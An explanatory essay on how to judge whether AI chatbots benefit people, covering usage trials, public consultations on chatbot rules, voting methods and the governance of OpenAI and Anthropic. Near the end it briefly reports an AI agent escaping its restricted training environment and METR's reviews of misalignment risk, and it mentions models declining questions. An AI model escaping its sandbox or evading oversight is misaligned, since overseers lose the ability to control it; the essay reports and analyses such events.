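OpenAI could learn much more from its A/B tests by running them for longer and asking users about their lives. For example, it could give a random group of users a new version of ChatGPT for six months while another group kept the old one. It could then compare how lonely people in each group were, what their friendships were like and whether they thought, looking back, that they had spent their time well. OpenAI has so many users that it could easily recruit enough to detect an effect as small as the one in the loneliness trial, about 0.05 standard deviations. That would take roughly 6,400 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start.

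Comparing a new version of a chatbot with the old one would show whether the new one was better, but both might be bad for people. To find out, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use chatbots, which is difficult to arrange because people can switch to a rival product. Researchers could pay volunteers to stop using all chatbots for a few months, but those who agreed would probably be less attached to them than most users. Such a comparison is easier to run in schools because teachers control what happens in lessons.

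An average effect can also hide harm to a minority. In Maryland, the estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university. Researchers should therefore decide before a trial which groups to examine, such as people who are already lonely.

Companies that test their own products have an interest in the result. Google partly dealt with this in Sierra Leone by registering its plan in advance and paying an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to run the tests and score them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper on the loneliness trial, which still reported unflattering findings about heavy use. Outside researchers could not easily run the ideal chatbot trial alone, because only OpenAI can decide which version of ChatGPT each person gets.

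A result is most useful when someone will act on it. Barshay reports that Maryland's provost asked for the trial before any release of the university's assistant to all 40,000 students. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider release. OpenAI went ahead with GPT-4o despite a much weaker warning, from a few testers who thought something was off.

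During a long trial, the AI may change before researchers can measure its effects on people's lives. Google switched to a newer Gemini model two-thirds of the way through its trial in Sierra Leone, and a two-year study of a chatbot would probably outlast several versions of it. Researchers can partly get around this by testing design choices that companies carry over from one model to the next, such as whether a tutor gives answers or hints, or whether a companion chatbot encourages people to see their friends.

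## Who decides what counts as benefit

Trials can measure how a chatbot affects people's loneliness and friendships, but someone has to decide which matters more, and at present the company that makes the chatbot usually does. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have asked members of the public what they want, but have given them very little power to decide.

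### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works to give the public a say in technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one.

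The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says this method is appealing because members of the public can read the principles and help write them. The usual alternative is to train a model on the choices of hired raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls those choices opaque because it is hard to tell which values they express.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The company did not track race, so the researchers could not match the sample by race. They also screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority, including people whose jobs AI would affect.

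Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation to participants as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. Each person had to respond to at least 30 statements with "agree", "disagree" or "pass" before adding any. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution.

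Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Some removals took technical judgement. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

### From votes to principles

The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into groups who tended to vote alike, and found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports.) Each statement *s* then received a score for consensus across the groups:

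GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A, *s*) × *P*(agree | group B, *s*)

Each *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. Multiplying these probabilities penalises a statement that one group dislikes. Suppose 98% of group A and 65% of group B support one rule, while 86% of each group support another. Both rules have about 86% support overall, but the first scores 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64 and the second scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74.

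The cut-off was 0.723, so the second rule would pass and the first would fail. Huang and colleagues set it by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length so that training was more likely to work. As a result, a rule needed about 85% support in both groups, and more than half of the 275 statements were left out. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, more of the public's statements would have been included.

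*Alignment as Jurisprudence* praises the experiment but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the scoring protects a group of 386 people from being outvoted by 708. But it protects only people who vote alike on many subjects. Suppose participants propose that the chatbot should answer with diagrams whenever it can. If blind people make up 2% of each group and are the only ones to object, the proposal scores 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96 and passes easily.

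Finally, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Two or three people did this independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but they still had to judge when two participants meant the same thing.

### How the public's model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's concentrated more on preventing bad behaviour.

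| Test | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as a rating from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The bias test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle on access. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

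Human raters also compared how harmful the models were, and the models' scores differed by 22 points. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. The difference is small either way, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

The models sometimes handled controversial questions differently. When asked whether astronauts had faked the moon landing, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model declined political questions more often, and its answers matched the opinions of every American political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model's did. This may be what the participants wanted, because people can hold strong political views and still prefer a chatbot that avoids political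 questions.

Participants in the experiment voted on each principle separately, so nobody decided what the model should do when respect conflicts with honesty. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not tested how far such models follow any specific principle.

Instead of writing a long list of rules, a developer could tell a model to do what is good for humanity. *C3AI* cites research in which a few general principles of this kind made models fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over their behaviour. But a model given such a general instruction would have to rely on whatever it had learned from its developer's training data about what is good.

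### Three later consultations

Companies have since consulted more people, in more countries, but none of the later exercises let participants vote rules into a model's constitution.

| Exercise | People consulted | Subject | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans who had heard of generative AI | Rules for a chatbot, which they proposed and voted on | The researchers chose the method, and Anthropic controlled its products |
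| Collective alignment, August 2025 | Over 1,000 people worldwide | How OpenAI's models should behave | OpenAI |
| Interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | What they wanted from AI, whether they had got it, and what they feared | Anthropic |
| Code of conduct, September 2026 | Experts and focus groups, then anyone who wished to comment | A draft code for Microsoft's own models | Microsoft |

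OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, it deferred other proposed changes and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also released the data, so outsiders can check how it interpreted the answers.

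If researchers surveyed a thousand people by drawing 50 at random from each of 20 countries, an estimate for any one country could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points. The combined results could show broad agreement even if most people in one country objected.

Anthropic interviewed many more people for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, in which users of its AI model Claude describe their hopes and fears for the technology. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that the interviews took seven days and included the question "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude conducted them in 70 languages, adjusting its questions to each person's answers. It also sorted the replies into themes, and Anthropic had researchers help check and interpret Claude's analyses.

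Open-ended questions can reveal needs that a vote on rules would miss. In a study that interviewed Claude users, an American freelancer said Claude had helped lead to the right diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. But the study left out people who avoid AI, can't afford it or lost work to it without ever using it, and interviewing more users would not correct this. Claude also conducted the interviews, which may have made people more polite about it.

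Microsoft consulted the public at a later stage. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the document took five to six months to write. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, reports that Microsoft consulted business leaders, focus groups from the public, and experts in fields including law and philosophy before releasing the draft. The released draft already described benefit as human control over AI, so that people can live "healthier, happier, and more productive lives". People who thought friendship or fairness mattered more had six weeks to comment, but Microsoft would decide whether to change the text. It promised a revised version towards the end of 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December.

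When announcing the consultation, Nadella wrote that advanced AI capabilities "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", as IANS reported. Inviting comments gives Microsoft more views to consider, but it does not change who has control.

### How the voting method can settle the result

Even a company that promised to obey the public would have to choose a way of counting votes. Suppose 100 people are deciding what a chatbot should do about users who talk to it every night, and they have three possible rules:

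- Limit: end the conversation after an hour.
- Nudge: suggest that the user see friends.
- Freedom: let the user carry on.

The voters fall into three groups. One worries about dependence and wants the firmest rule. Another likes gentle advice but not compulsion. The third wants no interference, but would prefer a simple time limit to a chatbot that nags.

| Group | Voters | Favourite | Next | Last |
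|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 40 | Limit | Nudge | Freedom |
| Moderate | 35 | Nudge | Freedom | Limit |
| Independent | 25 | Freedom | Limit | Nudge |

When voters compare two rules at a time, Limit beats Nudge by 65 to 35, Nudge beats Freedom by 75 to 25, and Freedom beats Limit by 60 to 40. Whichever rule the company adopts, a majority would prefer another, even though each voter ranks the three consistently.

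The winner therefore depends on the method:

- If people vote only for their favourite, Limit wins with 40 votes.
- If a favourite earns two points and a second choice one, Nudge wins with 110 points to 105 for Limit and 85 for Freedom.
- If people vote on Limit against Nudge and then on the winner against Freedom, Freedom wins. By changing the order, an organiser who knew the rankings could make any of the three win.
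- If people simply agree with their top two rules and the organiser multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, as in Collective Constitutional AI, every rule scores zero because one group rejects it. None would reach the 90% support required at Asilomar either.

When no rule passes, the company decides by default, so a demanding threshold can increase a developer's power as well as protect minorities.

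Discussion might remove the circle. If the independent group heard evidence that users don't mind occasional suggestions, its members might come to prefer Nudge to Limit. Nudge would then beat Limit by 60 to 40 and still beat Freedom. Huang and colleagues contrast such deliberation, as in a citizens' assembly, with methods that only add up people's existing preferences. They present Polis as an attempt to combine the two, because participants can raise new ideas for others to vote on. But discussion takes time and can leave people as divided as before.

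Cycles are probably uncommon when people mostly agree, as participants in the 2023 experiment did. The typical statement had far more supporters than opponents, or the reverse. Many of the statements were also easy to accept. Voting on whether a chatbot should be respectful, for example, doesn't require the harder choices that produce cycles.

### Who should have authority

Experts have a good claim to decide because many of the questions are technical. For example, voters cannot tell whether talking to a chatbot every night relieves loneliness without a well-designed trial. Experts also know what a model can do, as the researchers showed when they removed the rule about reporting crimes. But this knowledge does not determine which effects matter more, and the public's greater emphasis on disability access suggests that a small group of specialists can miss things. *Chain of Alignment* (2024)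 proposes combining the public's will with expert knowledge. One sensible way to do this is to let the public choose the goals and experts work out how to reach them. But the two jobs overlap, because an expert who decides how to measure loneliness also influences what counts as success.

Those who favour elected governments point out that voters can remove a government and that governments can force companies to obey. In the European Union, for example, the European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* invited anyone with an interest to comment on a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. As The Decoder reported, the Commission could approve the finished code for the whole EU, or write its own rules if it found the code inadequate. These commenters had no more authority than Microsoft's did, but the Commission answers to an elected parliament.

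The best objection to letting elected governments decide is that each answers only to its own voters, while people in 159 countries use Claude. If the United States allowed a chatbot that harmed teenagers in Kenya, Kenyans could not vote the American government out. They could ask their own government to restrict the product, but a small country may have little influence over a foreign company. Governments may also choose not to act. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that when heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump dismissed predictions of disaster as exaggerated. A defender of democratic control can answer that voters are entitled to a government that disagrees with AI companies about the danger.

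Affected people know things about their own lives that experts and officials don't. A blind user, for example, knows at once that an answer made of diagrams is useless to them. This is a good reason to ask affected people about almost any product, but a weaker reason to let them decide, because they often want opposite things. A cheap translation tool affects both translators and their customers, and knowing what each side needs doesn't show how to weigh those needs against each other. If everyone affected has an equal vote, millions of customers who save a few dollars will outvote thousands of translators who lose their living. Votes could instead be weighted by what each person has at stake, but someone would first have to measure the stakes.

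The remaining option is to let users choose for themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people customise its models within limits that reduce the risk of real harm. In the example of the three rules, each person could pick a favourite from a menu, so no vote would be needed. This also avoids much of the paternalism of deciding what is good for other people.

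Letting each user decide what counts as benefit works only when the effects fall mainly on that user. If a swindler uses the system, for example, the victims have no say. Even when a choice affects nobody else, the company still decides which options to offer and sets the default for anyone who never opens the settings. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot may also struggle to choose a sensible limit on their use, although someone could set one in advance.

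Users have the strongest claim to decide matters such as tone and reminders. Where a rule protects other people, someone needs the power to impose it on unwilling users and companies. Elected governments have the best claim to that power, although their decisions also affect people abroad, who usually can't vote for them. Experts and affected people can improve the rules without making the final decision.

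### Being consulted and having authority

People consulted by a developer have authority only if their decision stands when the developer disagrees. None of the four exercises gave participants that authority over a company's products, and the public is not known to have overruled a developer in any of them.

Collective Constitutional AI came closest to letting the public decide, because a model was trained on principles that participants had voted for and that Anthropic's own constitution lacked. But the model was an experiment, and Anthropic had no obligation to sell it. OpenAI changed its Model Spec after people disagreed with parts of it, but it chose which changes to make. Participants already agreed with most of the document, so the exercise was a weak test of what OpenAI would do if the public wanted something against its interests.

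Consultation can still do some good. A company may not know that its rules neglect disabled users, and may gladly fix them once someone points this out. Anthropic has promised to report openly on its progress towards its public benefit goals, which would make it easier for outsiders to notice if it ignored what people told it.

To give the public real authority, a company could announce before a vote how it will be run, what threshold a rule must meet and on what grounds the company may reject one, and bind itself by contract to adopt whatever passes. It could also give an outside body a veto. Some AI companies have boards or trustees with a duty to consider the public, but the public does not elect them. Suleyman told Herrera that one obstacle to letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies is finding a neutral third party, and a company choosing a body to hold a veto would face the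 same difficulty.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration would give the public a veto over superintelligence by requiring strong public support before anyone develops it. Legislators would still have to decide whose support counts, since a referendum in one country would leave out most of the people superintelligence would affect.

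## What a company charter to benefit humanity requires

The public has no binding say over AI companies' products. But two of the largest companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Google DeepMind also has a mission to benefit humanity, but it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, and the mission has no legal force.

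### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The newer wording gives directors more discretion, because they can justify a loss to people today by a gain decades away.

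The duty to balance matters most when someone offers the company a lot of money. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they thought he would run the site badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused the offer for the public's sake.

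However, the law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors who consider a product's harm to users and then choose profit have still balanced the two. Delaware law also protects any balancing decision by informed directors with no personal stake, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. In practice, the law allows directors to put the public first but rarely requires them to.

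Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion, so listing makes the threshold 10,000 times lower. A translator who lost work to Claude or a teenager harmed by ChatGPT might be able to sue over the harm, but could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

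The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. It may assess itself, and the law does not require it to use an outside standard.

### OpenAI from its charter to the Musk verdict

OpenAI was a non-profit when it published its charter in 2018. The charter describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, a stronger commitment than balancing humanity's interests against others, although humanity cannot sue to enforce it. OpenAI also made the unusually specific promise that, if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise could mean giving up its whole business, but OpenAI would decide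 whether a rival shared its values.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors but was under the non-profit's control. The company capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. If an early investor put in $10 million and the stake grew a thousandfold, to $10 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $9 billion.

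OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares instead. The investor in the example would now keep all $10 billion, while the Foundation would gain from any growth in the company, even if investors' returns never reached the old caps. The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, but may do worse if it is extremely successful, which is when its technology would affect humanity most.

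The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they could have challenged the change in court. They let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions, including these:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and ignore the stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
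- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The second condition goes further than Delaware's law on public benefit corporations because it makes the mission override profit, but only on safety and security. If OpenAI had to choose between a profitable advertising tool and a less profitable tool for diagnosing malaria, the directors would only have to balance the mission against profit. The Foundation was also not very independent at first, since nearly all of its directors sat on the company's board.

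Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a for-profit business. In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit because he had brought it too late. The jury did not decide what benefiting humanity requires or whether the restructuring was consistent with it. The attorneys general are still the outsiders best placed to challenge OpenAI's view of its mission.

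### How empowerment differs from benefit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the company's aim in different words. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control. They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

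People are empowered, in the ordinary sense, when they can do more of what they choose. This is close to the capability approach. OpenAI has elsewhere explained that AI should work for people by "helping them pursue their own goals, increasing their capabilities" and spreading the benefits widely, so it seems to regard empowerment as the main way to benefit people. But the two can come apart:

- A car that overrides its driver to prevent a crash benefits the driver by taking away some control.
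- A casino app that never closes gives a compulsive gambler one more option and may ruin them.
- A landlord whose AI finds every legal route to eviction has gained power, but the tenants have lost some.

The third case is the hardest for anyone who wants to maximise empowerment, because some power is power over other people. If AI lets one company do a thousand times more and everyone else do slightly more, total empowerment rises, but most people may have less say over their lives. OpenAI addresses part of this problem in *Our principles*, where it promises to resist the concentration of power and to have key decisions made democratically, "not just made by AI labs".

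Empowerment has an advantage over benefit as an aim because a developer can pursue it without deciding what is good for people. It also suits a company that sells access to powerful tools. The Decoder points out that Altman's principles focus on giving users access to AI and do not mention having many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still describe itself as spreading power. People who rely on one company for most of what they can do would lose those abilities if it stopped serving them.

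Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on capability limits that loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that they prove their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave the correct next word a one-in-eight chance every time would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score. Perplexity measures a model's capability, but not how much power its users have gained.

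Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a fair description of what binds OpenAI today. But Altman and Brockman did tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, and other laboratories could turn that condition into a definite test.

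### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general imposed conditions on it. It created its own oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees work to hold the company to its mission. Announcing in July that the economist Ben Bernanke had joined them, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

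The trust acts by choosing directors. Before the company filed to go public, it could elect four of the seven, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. In its filing, Anthropic still describes the directors whom the trust elects as a majority, but Ortutay's account of the new rules is less simple:

| Seats | How they are filled after the share sale |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust elects them |
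| Three | Other stockholders elect them, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes |
| One | The trust nominates a candidate, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must agree |

If the board split over the mission, the trust could count on at most three directors it had chosen freely. A director acceptable to both the trust and the founders would cast the deciding vote. Gadinis adds that the trust cannot make everyday decisions. If the trust disagrees with the directors, it has to remove them, and it may be unable to remove a majority.

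The founders get their votes from a single share that has no financial value and belongs to one of five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the five classes is for sale, and that the founders lose control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds their share. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. As loops noted, the agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October, so outsiders could not check how the trust's powers might end.

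The founders' control protects the mission from investors who want quick profits, as long as the founders judge well what serves the mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley often sincerely believe their work benefits humanity, but may not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit.

OpenAI's guardian has more power on paper:

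| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian of the mission | A non-profit foundation with a large stake in the company | Five trustees with no stake |
| Power over the board | Appoints and removes directors | Elects three of seven and shares the choice of a fourth |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, through its safety committee | Only by changing the directors |
| Safety against profit | Directors must consider only the mission | Directors must balance the two |
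| Who can go to court | Attorneys general and large stockholders | Large stockholders |

Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation in one respect, because they gain nothing if Anthropic's shares rise. The Foundation pays for its charitable work from its stake in OpenAI, so delaying a profitable model could leave it with less money to give away.

### How Anthropic judges its own success

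Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by an AI company to define success at benefiting humanity. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, twice as often as the law requires. The report divides the company's purpose into five "pillars" and names an outcome for each. The third column below gives some of the evidence that Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered in the report and elsewhere. The last column suggests results that would count as failure.

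| Pillar | What success would be | Some of the evidence offered | What failure could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Developers can build and use powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | Strong safeguards against biological weapons, and regular risk reports | Outside experts cannot confirm that a new model is safe, and Anthropic releases it anyway |
| Safety as a universal practice | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, and the law enforces them | Support for SB 53, a California law on advanced AI | Anthropic lobbies for weaker rules than states already have |
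| Democracy and stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | Support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China | Governments use Claude to suppress opponents |
| Prosperity and flourishing | Growth lets every person pursue a good life | Claude designed new proteins of a kind that many medicines use | Output grows but most people's lives do not improve |
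| Shared benefits | The benefits reach people everywhere | Health work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Burkina Faso | Nearly all of the gains go to rich countries |

None of the five outcomes includes a number or a date. All describe a state of the world that nobody has reached, so Anthropic could miss all five this year and still fairly claim to be making progress. Most also depend on governments and other companies. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that Anthropic controls some outcomes directly and can achieve others only with partners. Anthropic therefore might not be responsible for success or failure in making safety universal.

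The outcomes also reflect a particular view of what benefit is. Prosperity counts because it "empowers every person to pursue a good life". This resembles the capability approach and lets people decide what a good life is. The third pillar assumes that humanity benefits if democracies hold the lead in AI, and many people outside those countries would disagree.

In one example from the foreword, aid workers in Burkina Faso asked Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The dashboards also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The gap may reflect missing records, and the team is investigating. If it is real, clinics could save lives by finding out why and responding. The foreword does not report how many patients got better care as a result, or whether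 the team could have made the dashboards with ordinary software.

The World Health Organization's Africa office used to take up to a day to write a situation report on an Ebola outbreak in the Congo, and with Claude it takes less than an hour. That is good evidence that Claude saves time, but not yet that it reduces infections. People also used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, and the benefit depends on how many they fixed before attackers found them. The foreword also draws on the interviews with 81,000 Claude users, whose stories of reading *Hamlet* or cooking with a parent show that some people benefit, but not how many.

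Anthropic wrote the assessment of all five pillars, and the trust contributed a closing commentary. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but they are part of its governance and depend on it for much of what they know. An independent assessor could choose which projects to examine, including ones that failed.

### An outside view of the safety pillar

METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has examined part of the first pillar. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate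 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This finding makes the first pillar seem far from being achieved. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do very much, it becomes more dangerous as its developer improves it, and Anthropic earns its money by improving models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that the company raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in a safety filter that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

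Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

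METR also disagreed with some of Anthropic's judgements. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

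The trust could make such checks more routine. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust may ask for an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing findings that embarrass it and for giving METR access, but METR's reviews give little support to any claim that the technical problems of safety are close to being solved.

### A fund that grows with the company

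Anthropic also plans to benefit people by giving money away. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund might donate to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers AI has harmed.

If the baseline is $1 trillion, the first 5% is worth $50 billion. If the company's value rises to $1.5 trillion, the same shares are worth $75 billion. The board decides whether to add another 2%, worth $30 billion, which would bring the fund to $105 billion.

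These are very large sums for any charitable project, but Anthropic will own the fund outright. It chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could move between different forms of giving. The shares will therefore stay under Anthropic's control until the fund spends them, and nobody outside the company has a clear right to require the fund to spend them.

The fund may help with the fifth pillar, because it can send money to people who would never buy an AI product. It does not help settle conflicts between growth and safety, and may make them harder to settle. If releasing a risky model would raise the company's value, the release would also increase the fund, so a director could cite the public benefit as a reason to release the model.

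### Whether profit always wins

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Lévesque concluded that the structures differ but that all three companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". The main reason is that AI costs so much to build that companies must keep raising money, and investors expect a return.

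Anthropic's accounts show how strong this pressure is. Lévesque cites a filing in which the company reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than nine years of revenue at the rate of those nine months. Revenue has grown quickly, but a company with such commitments cannot easily sell less.

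Taken literally, Lévesque's conclusion means that no AI company ever gives up money for its mission, and several recent decisions count against this. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its restricted training environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Days before the pause, Altman had argued that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

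Both decisions required only small sacrifices from OpenAI. The pause lasted less than two weeks, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decisions may also have been good for business. Suppose releasing a flawed model would earn $300 million but carry a 10% chance of an incident that costs $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss is $500 million, more than the release would earn, so a company that cared only about profit would shelve the model too. To show that it acted because of its mission, a company would have to accept a loss it did not expect to recover.

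Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, follows an argument between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering out biological risks aggressively, and clashing with the US Department of War. He admitted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one. Calvin pointed to huge computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws.

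Calvin's most serious example is that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Dropping the commitment supports Lévesque's argument better than any computing deal does, because the commitment would have applied exactly when safety and revenue conflict. OpenAI also wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind.

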